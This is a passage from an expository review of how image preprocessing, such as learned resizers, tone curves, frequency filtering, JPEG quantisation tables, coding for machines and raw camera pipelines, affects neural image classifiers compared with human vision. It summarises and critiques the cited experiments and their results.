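| ResNet-50 | 24.7 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 21.9 (448 pixels) |
| MobileNet-v2 | 29.5 | 28.4 | 29.1 | 26.1 (448 pixels) |

All four classifiers improved, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. The second column slightly overstates the resizer's performance because it shows the best of five input sizes, as measured on the test images.

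### Sharpened pictures and shifted colours

The learned resizers strengthen high-frequency detail. Those trained with Inception-v2, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 tend to produce pictures that look over-sharpened. The pictures from the one trained with MobileNet-v2 are less extreme, and Talebi and Milanfar suggest that this may explain MobileNet-v2's smaller gain. Fine detail varies little in ordinary photographs, so sharpening it could help for the same reason that whitening speeds up training, but nobody has tested that explanation on these resizers.

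Talebi and Milanfar also trained resizers for a different task, predicting the average quality score that people gave a photograph. The correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.662 to 0.686 for Inception-v2 and from 0.642 to 0.671 for EfficientNet-b0. The resizer trained with Inception-v2 mostly changed fine detail, while the one trained with EfficientNet-b0 barely changed the detail but shifted the colours strongly.

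The colour shift may have had no effect on the predictions, because EfficientNet was being trained at the same time and could compensate in its first layer. This could explain why the shift appeared even though the task depends on human taste. The shift is even weaker evidence of a preference than AlexNet's pink pictures, because AlexNet's weights were fixed and could not adjust to the tint.

### Where the gain comes from

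Shrinking photographs better explains only part of the improvement. In the table's third column, the resizer receives a 224-pixel image and returns one of the same size, so it has no extra detail to pass on. This version still accounts for 1.0 of the 1.7 points gained by ResNet-50 and 2.6 of the 2.7 gained by Inception-v2.

Larger images often help more than a learned resizer does. ResNet-50 reached an error of 21.9 percent with plain bilinear resizing to 448 pixels, although this took 27.9 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with 8.6 billion for the best version with a resizer. Bilinear resizing to 256 pixels took a similar 9.1 billion operations but had a higher error than the resizer version, at 23.5 percent. MobileNet-v2 uses so little arithmetic that adding the resizer at least triples it. The resizer version had an error of 28.4 percent with 2.2 billion operations, while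 plain 320-pixel images gave 27.2 percent with 1.2 billion.

Extra training is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains. Each classifier had finished its ordinary training and then trained further alongside the resizer. Talebi and Milanfar report no control in which the classifier trained equally long with bilinearly resized images. This matters most for DenseNet-121, which gained the most. Its starting error was 33.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the standard DenseNet-121 in Böhle and colleagues' comparison. A network that far from its usual accuracy might have improved from more training alone.

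A later experiment by the same group comes closer to the missing control. Tu, Milanfar and Talebi (2023), in *MULLER*, designed a resizer with only four trainable parameters:

output = R(x) + Σ tanh(αᵢ R(Dᵢx) + βᵢ)

R is ordinary resizing, and each Dᵢ extracts detail at one scale by taking the difference between a more blurred and a less blurred copy of the photograph. The sum covers two scales, and training sets only the strength α and the shift β for each.

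Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the large classifier MaxViT, pre-trained on one of two very large image collections, with and without this resizer. The resizer added 0.6 to 0.8 points of ImageNet accuracy. This is better evidence of a real benefit than the 2021 results, though larger images again raised accuracy more. One version of MaxViT scored 86.63 percent with ordinary 224-pixel images, 87.40 percent with the resizer, and 88.38 percent with 512-pixel images, which took nearly six times the arithmetic.

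The new resizer, with four parameters, also improved accuracy at least as much as the older one, with 11,900. When Tu and colleagues trained both to shrink 512-pixel images to 224, each raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.3 to 76.2 percent. MobileNet-v2's accuracy rose from 70.5 to 71.5 percent with the older resizer and to 71.8 percent with the new one, which adds almost no computation. The new resizer's pictures have more contrast and detail than ordinarily resized ones but still look natural, and Tu and colleagues judge that some look better. The harsh look of the 2021 pictures therefore seems to have been unnecessary for the gain in accuracy.

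### Learned colour transforms

A front end can also keep the pixel grid and change only the colours. Mishkin and colleagues trained CaffeNet on three fixed colour codings, and it scored 47.1 percent on RGB, 45.8 on YCbCr and 45.1 on HSV. They also learned a colour coding by putting a tiny network of convolutions one pixel wide in front of CaffeNet and training the two together. Each pixel's new values depend only on its own red, green and blue values.

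The tiny network needs a nonlinear step because CaffeNet's first layer can already compute weighted sums of the colour values. The best version expands the three colour values to ten, shrinks the negative ones by a constant factor, and combines the ten into three new values. It reached 48.5 percent, 1.4 points more than plain RGB. Four variants with the same nonlinear step, including one that also received the logarithm of each colour value, scored between 48.0 and 48.3 percent.

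Another version had the same layout as the best one but used tanh as its nonlinear step, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. Its accuracy was 46.3 percent, below plain RGB and 2.2 points below the best version. That 2.2-point difference is larger than the gain from learning the colours.

All the learned transforms except the tanh version did better than every standard colour coding that Mishkin and colleagues tried, but unlike the standard codings, they also made the network deeper. In the same series of tests, changing the learning rate schedule gained 2.2 points with no change to the input. A gain of 1.4 points from a single run is therefore modest evidence that CaffeNet needed a different colour coding.

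### Learned tone curves

A tone curve is a narrower kind of recoding. It gives each colour value a new value by the same rule everywhere in the picture, as gamma encoding does. Huang and Huang (2026), in *GC-ART*, used curves of the form

f(x) = (ax² + bx) / (dx² + ex + 1), with b = d + e + 1 − a

The condition on b keeps black at 0 and white at 1. With a and d near 0 and e at 1, the curve is close to 2x/(x + 1) and raises 0.5 to 0.67. With a at 1 and d and e near 0, it is close to x² and lowers 0.5 to 0.25. A network with 643 parameters receives a histogram of each colour channel and sets a, d and e for that channel, so every image gets its own curves. The loss penalizes curves that would make a brighter value darker than a dimmer one.

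Huang and Huang trained this front end together with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both from scratch. They also trained classifiers on images preprocessed with fixed treatments, including histogram equalisation, which spreads an image's values evenly over the available range. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs and, for altered test images, over five strengths of alteration.

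| Treatment | Unaltered | Brightened | Low contrast | Darkened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.23 | 85.77 | 46.27 | 85.87 |
| GC-ART | 92.12 | 85.44 | 48.45 | 87.24 |
| Fixed gamma curve (2.2) | 92.24 | 85.78 | 47.68 | 88.66 |
| Histogram equalisation | 89.81 | 82.00 | 89.12 | 89.72 |

The learned curves did not improve accuracy on unaltered images. Two other gamma settings, 1.5 and 3.0, gave 92.21 and 92.35 percent. ResNet-18's accuracy stayed within a quarter of a point whether it trained from the start with a fixed curve, a learned curve or no curve. Histogram equalisation, however, lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

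GC-ART's advantage appears on low-contrast images, where it beat the untreated network by 2.2 points. A fixed gamma of 3.0 scored 48.01 percent, within half a point of GC-ART, and histogram equalisation beat GC-ART by 41 points. Equalisation replaces each pixel value with one based on its rank within the image. Lowering the contrast of the whole image hardly changes those ranks, so the classifier receives nearly the same picture as it would at the original contrast.

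Learning such a correction by gradient descent would have done little to lower GC-ART's training error, because the training images included randomly darkened ones but none with artificially lowered contrast. Huang and Huang note that equalisation may lose its advantage on real night photographs, where light varies across the scene.

### Moving a front end to another network

If a front end has found a coding that suits classifiers in general, its images should also help a classifier it was not trained with. Talebi and Milanfar tried their resizers on other networks, and accuracy mostly fell. It recovered after they trained the resizer and the new classifier together for about four passes through the training images. DenseNet-121 then had an error of 29.7 percent with a resizer first trained with ResNet-50, compared with 30.2 percent with its own. The ResNet-50 resizer was therefore a good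 starting point, but the joint training changed both the resizer and the classifier, so the recovery does not show that images made for ResNet-50 suit DenseNet-121.

The four-parameter resizer transferred between classifiers without further training. When Tu and colleagues swapped the learned values among ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and EfficientNet-B0, no network lost more than 0.3 points. With so few parameters, the resizer can do little besides adjust contrast and detail, so it can hardly learn a coding that only one classifier can use.

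Freezing the classifier is another way to limit such arrangements. In *Exploring Simple and Transferable Recognition-Aware Image Processing*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained networks to enlarge small images, remove noise or repair JPEG damage. The loss combined the output's distance from the undamaged picture with the error of a frozen classifier. The gains in accuracy carried over to other classifier architectures and other recognition tasks. In *URIE*, Son, Kang and colleagues also sought a single front end that helps existing models recognize distorted images without retraining.

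### What a natural appearance costs

Many front ends have to serve people as well as classifiers, so their loss includes a penalty for unnatural pictures. *Classification Driven Dynamic Image Enhancement* (Sharma, Diba and colleagues, 2017) trained enhancement filters and a classifier jointly, adding the squared error of the enhanced image to the classification error. *Task-Driven Super Resolution* (Haris, Shakhnarovich and Ukita, 2018) similarly combined a term for picture quality with the error of an object detector.

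One would expect such a penalty to lower accuracy, because the front end is otherwise trained only to improve classification. In Talebi and Milanfar's comparison with the method of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, ResNet-50's error on images that had been shrunk, made noisy or heavily compressed was 0.4 to 0.7 points lower with the unconstrained resizer. The penalty may not fully explain this difference, because the resizer's classifier was also free to adapt, while the other method kept its classifier frozen.

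Either difference could explain the gap, so it does not show how much the penalty lowers accuracy. The four-parameter resizer suggests that the loss can be small, since its pictures stayed natural and its classifiers were about as accurate as those with the older resizer.

A factory experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because only the loss changed between versions. BuiDinh, NguyenQuang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Joint Training of Super-Resolution and Compression Artifact Removal*, shrank photographs of circuit boards to a quarter of their width and height and compressed them as JPEG files. A front end then restored the pictures for a frozen detector that looks for defects. They measured detection by mean average precision, on which 1 is perfect, and fidelity by the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where 3 decibels less means about twice the squared error. One of their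 front ends gave these results at a JPEG quality setting of 40:

| Training loss | Detection | Fidelity (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity only | 0.440 | 32.54 |
| Fidelity and detection, fixed weights | 0.877 | 28.79 |
| Fidelity and detection, weights adjusted during training | 0.887 | 29.61 |

Training for fidelity alone halved the detection score, so a picture close to the original in pixel values can still lack information the detector uses. The table has no version trained for detection alone, so it does not show how much the fidelity term itself lowers the detection score. But the version with adjusted weights did better on both measures than the one with fixed weights, so higher fidelity need not mean worse detection.

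## Detail that networks use and people miss: frequency and compression tests

The defect detector in the circuit-board experiment did badly on pictures that were close to the originals in pixel values. Researchers can test directly for differences between what networks and people use by removing part of an image and checking whether both stop recognizing the object at the same point. If a network's accuracy falls while people notice no change, the network was probably using detail that people miss. If people fail first, the network can recognize the object from evidence that people can't use.

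A frozen classifier may fail on altered pictures only because it wasn't trained on them, so some experimenters train new networks on such pictures. The evidence about people is often weaker than the evidence about networks, because many experimenters judged a few pictures by eye instead of testing viewers.

### Fine detail on its own

*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the Fourier transform to split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which contains the waves with frequencies up to some radius r, and a high-frequency part, which contains the rest. The two parts add up to the original image. The paper shows eight test images for which a ResNet-18 labelled the original and the high-frequency part correctly but got the low-frequency part wrong. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost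 the same as the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible.

Eight selected images show that this can happen but not how often. Wang and colleagues also assume, without testing viewers, that people perceive only the low-frequency part. Their broader test gives fine detail a smaller role. They trained new networks on one part of the images and tested them on complete ones, where guessing would score 10 percent:

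| Radius r | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

A network trained on complete images scored 85.6 percent. With r = 4, the low-frequency part has only about 5 percent of the coefficients but was enough to reach 61.7 percent.

The last column understates what fine detail contains, because those networks were first given low frequencies in the test. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, networks given only high frequencies reached more than 50 percent accuracy on pictures in which people can see almost nothing. With only the lowest frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30 percent.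 Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would be right 0.1 percent of the time.

Yin and colleagues had to increase the contrast of the high-frequency pictures to print them. This adds no information about the object but makes the detail visible, so part of what people miss is faint rather than too fine to see. A network can make up for low contrast with larger weights, so a fair human test would use the higher-contrast versions.

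Removing fine detail also makes some objects harder for both people and networks to recognize. Wang and colleagues tested an object detector, RetinaNet, on 5,000 photographs. Its mean average precision fell from 35.6 percent to 27.5 percent when it was given only the low-frequency part of each photograph, and to 10.7 percent with only the high-frequency part. Without the fine detail, it missed some small objects that had become unclear to people too. But in 1,684 photographs it detected some objects better without the fine detail, and Wang and colleagues could not see why.

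### Training images that look mislabelled

The previous experiments removed whole frequency bands. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, instead looked for useful patterns that a small adversarial perturbation can reverse. They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes with labels y = +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

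average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it remains so under the worst allowed perturbation δ:

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose that, for a feature f and label y, y · f(x) averages 0.1, and a perturbation too small for people to notice can lower it by 0.3 in every image. The feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can lower the average to −0.2, so that the feature points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature *non-robust*.

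To test whether a network can learn from these features alone, they built a training set by choosing a new label for each image, adjusting the pixels slightly until a trained classifier gave that label, and saving the adjusted image with that label. A picture that a person sees as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

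| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the hardest case. If the rule labels every dog "cat", a network that learned only from visible shapes could fit the training labels well but would get ordinary dogs wrong. The new network's 43.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows that it also learned the faint patterns added by the perturbations, and that those patterns occur in ordinary photographs of the right category.

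The perturbations may also have added some visible evidence for the new label. Ilyas and colleagues cite a test by Gabriel Goh, who found that such leakage could explain a small amount of the accuracy with random labels. With the fixed rule, the visible evidence is misleading, so leakage is a less likely explanation.

Some perturbations fool a network without containing a useful pattern. In a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructed adversarial images that reflect quirks of one classifier instead of regularities in photographs. These images do not fool other networks, and a new network cannot learn to classify from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that useful non-robust features exist and cause some of the vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of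 perturbation and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs".

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful the features are outside the task that produced them. They made one set of images that kept only the robust features of Tiny ImageNet and another that kept only the non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set, both with labels and by methods that need no labels, such as removing noise from images. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal activations. The table gives each method's accuracy as a share of its accuracy with natural images.

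| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Matching altered copies of the same image | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Removing noise | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. But they extracted these features from classifiers trained with labels, which may favour that way of training. The results in the table don't contradict the original finding for image classifiers, but they make it less likely that the faint patterns describe objects in a generally useful way.

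Non-robust features overlap with fine detail. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations that fool ordinary networks are mostly high-frequency. Those that fool a network after *robust training*, in which it trains on slightly altered images chosen to mislead it, are more low-frequency. But frequency does not fully describe what affects a network. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise whose strength at each frequency matched that of artificial fog. Its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46.3 percent, compared with 74.3 percent for an ordinary network.

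### The band of frequencies people use

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues gave the same test to 14 people, who had no time limit, and 76 trained networks. They took 1,100 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, turned them grey, reduced their contrast to 20 percent and added noise in one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide (its highest frequency was twice its lowest). The people and networks then chose a category for each picture.

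For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50 percent. The less noise this took, the more sensitive the viewer was to that band. They fitted a bell curve to the sensitivities and measured its width at half its height.

For people, the curve was 1.00 octave wide, with its peak at roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image, or one light–dark cycle every four to eight pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. The networks' curves ranged from 2.30 octaves wide, for a vision transformer, to 5.98 octaves, for a ResNet-50 with robust training. The upper edge of the band was therefore at twice the frequency of the lower edge for people, but at about 5 to 63 times for networks. Noise much coarser or finer than the human band hardly affected people but still made networks fail.

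This test measures sensitivity to noise, which is not quite the same as the use of information. A network trained on little such noise may fail on it even if it gains little from image detail at that frequency. Subramanian and colleagues point out that, even in people, removing a band gives different results from covering it with noise. The noise bands were also as wide as the human curve, so the one-octave figure is fairly coarse.

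They suggested that networks with a narrower band might be harder to fool, although robust training had widened the band. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this suggestion in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They first examined networks trained both to classify and to imitate activity in human visual cortex, along with some control networks. The networks that were harder to fool relied more on the human band, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

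Shao and colleagues then trained other networks to favour the human band. In 30 or 50 percent of the training images, they shifted the waves outside the band to random positions, which left those frequencies present but useless. These networks were no harder to fool than ordinary ones, and some were easier. Training networks to favour the lowest frequencies made them modestly harder to fool. The strong correlation therefore seems to be a by-product of imitating the brain, and a human-like frequency band does not by itself make a network robust.

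Blurring a network's images can nevertheless make its mistakes more like people's. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, measured this with *error consistency*, which is 1 if two viewers are right and wrong on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree no more than chance predicts. The images included noisy, stylised and otherwise altered photographs, which people had seen for 200 milliseconds each. Blurring the input to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large frozen classifier, raised its error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37. People saw the images without this added blur.

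The best blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. In a picture 224 pixels wide, this halves the strength of waves at about 17 cycles per image and leaves about 15 percent of it at 28 cycles and almost none at 56, so it removes most of the band that Subramanian and colleagues' viewers relied on. Viewing time may explain part of the conflict, since people are more sensitive to low frequencies when they see a picture only briefly, as Wolff and colleagues note. The two experiments also measured different outcomes, so neither result sets a fixed boundary between detail that people use and detail they miss.

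### A JPEG table based on image statistics

The fine detail that JPEG's quantisation tables discard can affect a network's accuracy. Liu and colleagues, who developed DeepN-JPEG, trained AlexNet on ImageNet pictures saved at JPEG quality 100, the highest setting, and tested it at quality 20. The quality-20 files were about a fifth of the size, and top-1 accuracy fell by about nine percentage points. Accuracy fell by about five points when they trained at quality 20 and tested at quality 100.

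Their argument for a different table starts from the gradient. Let F be the network's output, x a pixel, b one of the 64 cosine patterns and c its coefficient in the block. Then

∂F/∂b = ∂F/∂x · c

A pattern with a coefficient of zero contributes nothing, so Liu and colleagues infer that a network learns most from patterns with large coefficients, whatever their frequency. They sampled images from every ImageNet category, applied the DCT to each 8 × 8 block, and calculated the standard deviation s of each of the 64 coefficients. A high s means that the pattern is strong in many blocks.

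They ranked the patterns by s, put the top 6 in one group, the next 22 in a second and the remaining 36 in a third, and varied the steps for one group at a time. AlexNet's accuracy began to fall once the steps for the top group exceeded 5, while the weakest group tolerated steps of about 60. When they grouped the patterns by their position in JPEG's table instead, the limit for the weakest group was about 40. The final formula for the quantisation step Q has three pieces:

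Q = 255 − 9.75 s, if s is at most 20

Q = 80 − s, if s is between 20 and 60

Q = 240 − 3 s, if s is above 60

No step may be smaller than 5. A weak pattern with s = 15 gets a step of about 109, one with s = 40 gets 40, and a strong one with s = 100 gets the minimum. The first two pieces meet at s = 20, where both give 60. At s = 60, however, the step jumps from 20 to 60, although stronger patterns are supposed to get finer steps. The constant 240 may be a misprint, since 200 would join the pieces.

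DeepN-JPEG made files about 3.5 times smaller than JPEG at quality 100, with about the same accuracy, for AlexNet and four other networks. JPEG discards very little at quality 100, so a lower quality setting would also give much of the saving. The benefit of the new table is therefore the accuracy it keeps compared with ordinary JPEG at the same file size. Liu and colleagues say that JPEG can match that size at quality 50 or below, but with a significant loss of accuracy.

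The table is also less specific to networks than its name suggests. Liu and colleagues compute the values of s from the photographs alone and use a network only to choose the constants. Their other comparisons were with cruder methods. Deleting the three to nine highest frequencies reduced file size by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3, and using one step size for every frequency reduced it by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Both methods lost more accuracy as the files became smaller.

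### The retest with larger originals

ImageNet's pictures were JPEG files before DeepN-JPEG compressed them again, so part of their fine detail was already lost. In *Optimizing JPEG Quantization for Classification Networks*, Li, De Sa and Sampson (2020) started from the larger source photographs of ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the same categories. The photographs they downloaded averaged 1,933 × 1,592 pixels, and shrinking them to ImageNet's usual size removed the old compression artifacts.

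They then searched for tables that suited a frozen ResNet-50, using 2,500 pictures from 500 categories. There are about 10^154 possible tables. They drew 1,000 completely at random, and none did better than standard JPEG. They then drew 4,000 more and sorted the 64 random numbers in each so that higher frequencies never got finer steps than lower ones. Many of these did better than JPEG, and the best raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points at the same file size over most of JPEG's quality range.

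The sorting rule is the same general rule that JPEG takes from human vision, so ResNet-50 also does better when compression spares the low frequencies. The gain comes from adjusting the quantization steps within that order. The failures of the random tables do not prove that every good table is sorted, because 1,000 draws cover almost none of the possible tables.

Li, De Sa and Sampson also tried more elaborate searches, limited to a range around the best sorted tables. These gained up to 2.5 points on the pictures used for tuning. The advantage over the simple method disappeared on other pictures. The table gives the gain over JPEG at quality 50, in percentage points, for one quantisation table from each search, at about the same file size:

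| Search method | ImageNetV2 | Original ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted random tables | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| Random tables within limits | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Bayesian optimisation with local search | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Combination of five search methods | 0.73 | 1.17 |

All eight gains were statistically significant, but the test overstates the certainty because it compared averages over 100 random selections from the same pictures as if each selection were new evidence. Still, there was a gain with all four methods on both sets of images.

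A gain of about one point is a cautious estimate of what a better table could achieve, because ResNet-50 had trained on ordinary JPEG pictures, which favours the standard table, and Li, De Sa and Sampson report a positive first result from retraining the network. Their study measures accuracy at equal file size, while DeepN-JPEG measures file size against nearly uncompressed pictures, so the two do not contradict each other. Accuracy at equal file size is more relevant to whether a table made for human eyes is a poor one for networks.

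### Compression with the task in the objective

A new quantisation table changes 64 numbers and leaves the rest of JPEG alone. *Coding for machines* designs the whole compression method around a computer's task. Its basic objective is to minimise

bit rate + λ × task error

where λ sets how many bits a reduction in error is worth.

Kubiak and Hadfield (2021), in *TACTIC*, added a term for distortion of the picture:

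L = distortion + α × task error + β × bit rate

The compression network is a small autoencoder. The program rounds the encoder's output to whole numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from them for a classifier. Rounding has no useful gradient, so during training the program adds random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 instead. It estimates the bit rate from the probability p of each number, since an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for it. For example, a number that occurs one time in eight needs three bits.

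Kubiak and Hadfield trained a compression network and a classifier, Inception v3, together on 50 ImageNet categories, with α = 1 and the bit-rate term switched off. Accuracy was 58.7 percent, compared with 63.7 percent without the extra compression and 53.8 percent when they trained the same compression network for distortion alone and then trained a classifier on its output. The task term therefore raised accuracy by 4.9 points. It could have done this by improving the compression, the fit between the two networks, or both.

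They also compared the method with JPEG at very small file sizes, again training a classifier on each kind of compressed picture:

| Compression | Bits per pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 5.25 | 63.7% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 1.13 | 62.3% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 0.43 | 60.6% |
| JPEG, quality 2 | 0.241 | 54.2% |
| TACTIC, small weight on bit rate | 0.245 | 58.7% |
| TACTIC, large weight on bit rate | 0.069 | 55.6% |

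At about 0.24 bits per pixel, TACTIC was 4.5 points better than JPEG. This gap does not measure the difference between human and machine priorities, because JPEG at quality 2 is far outside its normal range and TACTIC is a learned method with a different design. A classifier trained on quality-50 JPEG pictures lost only 1.4 points, with about a fifth of the bits.

MPEG, the standards body behind most video formats, has a group on video coding for machines. That group recommends testing with tasks such as object detection (drawing a box around each object), instance segmentation (marking each object's exact outline) and keypoint detection (locating points such as a person's joints).

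### Just recognizable differences

Compression designed for human viewers often uses the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest distortion a viewer can detect. The counterpart for machines is the *just recognizable difference*, the point at which distortion makes a network's answer unacceptable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-task Just Recognizable Difference for Video Coding for Machines*, measured it for the three tasks MPEG recommends.

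They compressed 4,348 photographs with Versatile Video Coding, a recent video standard, at each of its 64 quality levels from 0 (finest) to 63 (coarsest). A network then processed every version. The answer for a person in the photograph counted as acceptable if the label was the same as for the original, the network's confidence was above 0.75, and the box, outline or set of keypoints had a similarity above 0.75 to the original answer. They located the threshold for 9,088 people per task:

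| Task | Average threshold |
|---|---|
| Object detection | 43.3 |
| Instance segmentation | 42.7 |
| Keypoint detection | 40.7 |

The quantisation step in this standard doubles every six levels, so the gap of 2.6 levels between the first and last tasks means detection tolerated steps about a third larger than keypoint detection did. The difference can be much greater in individual pictures. One picture had thresholds of 51 for detection, 39 for segmentation and 32 for keypoint detection, so detection tolerated steps about nine times as large as keypoint detection did.

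The thresholds depend heavily on what counts as acceptable. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues raised the required confidence and similarity from 0.65 to 0.85, the average detection threshold fell from 45.2 to 39.7, a drop about twice the gap between the tasks. Larger objects and objects near the centre tolerated more distortion. The average detection threshold was 46.6 in the centre and between 39 and 40 in two of the corners. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger surroundings a network can use near the centre, though central objects are often larger too.

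Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the thresholds, so that an encoder could save bits on objects that tolerate more distortion. The model's average error was 3.8 levels, more than the average gap between any two tasks. Still, detection and recognition scores at equal bit rate rose by an average of 3.9 percent with the video standard and 7.9 percent with JPEG.

These numbers are not directly comparable with human just noticeable differences. A person may notice blocky edges in a compressed photograph of a dog while still easily recognising the dog, but a just recognizable difference counts only distortion that makes the network's answer unacceptable. People would therefore be expected to have a lower threshold even if they and networks needed exactly the same detail to recognise objects. A direct comparison would require people to draw the boxes, outlines and keypoints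 on the same compressed pictures.

### Detail a network uses but can do without

A frozen network can depend on fine detail that a differently trained network hardly needs. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) tested networks on CIFAR-10 images reduced to their lowest frequencies. An ordinary network scored 18.6 percent, and one trained to respond mainly to low frequencies scored 78.3 percent. On ImageNet, a strong low-pass filter lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 7 percent and the low-frequency network's by about 1 percent. Much of the difference between networks and human vision in such tests therefore comes from training, since the blurred images still contain enough information to label most of them correctly.

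Networks and people differ little on photographs compressed at ordinary quality. Both need the low frequencies most, and tuning the compression table for a network instead of for human vision raises the network's accuracy by about one point. The differences are larger for patterns too faint for people to see without added contrast, and for noise outside the frequency band people use, which people can largely ignore. Networks can learn a good deal from the faint patterns, but rarely need them when the object's visible shape indicates the same label.

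## Raw measurements and pictures made for viewing

The compression experiments started from finished photographs. To produce a JPEG file, a camera adjusts its sensor's readings for human viewers and discards some of their information. Radio telescopes and medical scanners also record numbers that software later turns into pictures. In each case, a network can receive the measurements instead of the picture, and experimenters can compare the two inputs.

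### From sensor readings to a photograph

Each cell of a camera sensor measures how much light reaches it but not the light's colour. Manufacturers therefore cover the cells with colour filters, usually in the Bayer pattern, in which every 2 × 2 block has one red, one blue and two green filters. There are two green filters because the eye is more sensitive to green. The sensor produces a *raw image*, with one number per cell, typically of 12 bits, or 4,096 levels. If the camera's colours matched the screen's, a patch of the brown used in earlier examples would give readings of about 82 for red, 41 for each green and 20 for blue.

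The *camera pipeline* turns these readings into a picture. Its usual steps, as *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) and other descriptions list them, are these:

| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Black-level subtraction | Removes the constant reading that the sensor gives in darkness |
| White balance | Rescales each colour so that white objects look white |
| Demosaicing | Estimates the two missing colours in each cell from its neighbours |
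| Denoising | Smooths out random variation in the readings |
| Colour conversion | Mixes the camera's three colours into the screen's |
| Gamma encoding or tone mapping | Lightens dark areas relative to bright ones |
| JPEG compression | Reduces the size of the file |

Some of these steps lose no information except through rounding. In the pipeline of *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), tone mapping and colour correction are reversible, and most of the distortion comes from denoising and demosaicing. Demosaicing triples the number of values, but it calculates the new ones from the old, so it adds no information about the scene. If a network does better after such a step, the step has probably made the existing information easier to learn from.

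### Simulated raw images

Labelled raw images are scarce. *RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) reports that two common raw collections contain 4,259 and 2,230 photographs, while ImageNet contains more than a million. Because of this scarcity, two earlier teams made their own raw images by running the pipeline backwards on ordinary photographs.

Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson (2017), in *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision*, reversed the processing, reapplied selected steps and measured the effect on eight vision programs, five of them neural networks. The networks were *pre-trained* (they started with weights from earlier training) and then trained further on the converted images. Buckler and colleagues concluded that most of the programs need only demosaicing and gamma encoding. With these two steps alone, a 44-layer ResNet mislabelled 7.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images,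 compared with 6.3 percent for the original images. A face-recognition network did not need even gamma encoding. Its error was 8.65 percent on the original images and 8.13 percent without gamma encoding, a difference smaller than the usual variation between its training runs.

Simpler substitutes for demosaicing and gamma encoding worked nearly as well. Buckler and colleagues replaced demosaicing by merging each 2 × 2 block into a single RGB pixel and dropping one of the two green readings. This raised errors only slightly, so the programs seem to depend more on the three-colour layout than on carefully estimated colours. They replaced gamma encoding by simulating a sensor with logarithmically spaced levels. ResNet-20's error was 8.2 percent with eight bits per reading and 8.42 percent with five. They estimate that a camera built this way would use about a quarter of the usual energy. The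 simulation cannot show how much the extra bits of a real raw image would help, because it used eight-bit photographs, which no longer contain them.

In *ISP4ML*, Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues (2019) found a larger benefit from the full pipeline. (ISP stands for image signal processor, the chip that runs the pipeline.) They converted ImageNet into simulated raw images, with sensor noise and a wide range of brightness, then processed these with a software model of a commercial-grade pipeline. They trained new networks on each version. The small MobileNets were 7.0 percentage points more accurate on average with the processed images. Larger networks gained less. ResNet-50 scored 71.01 percent with processed images and 67.45 percent with raw ones, while ResNet-101 scored 72.34 and 70.07 percent.

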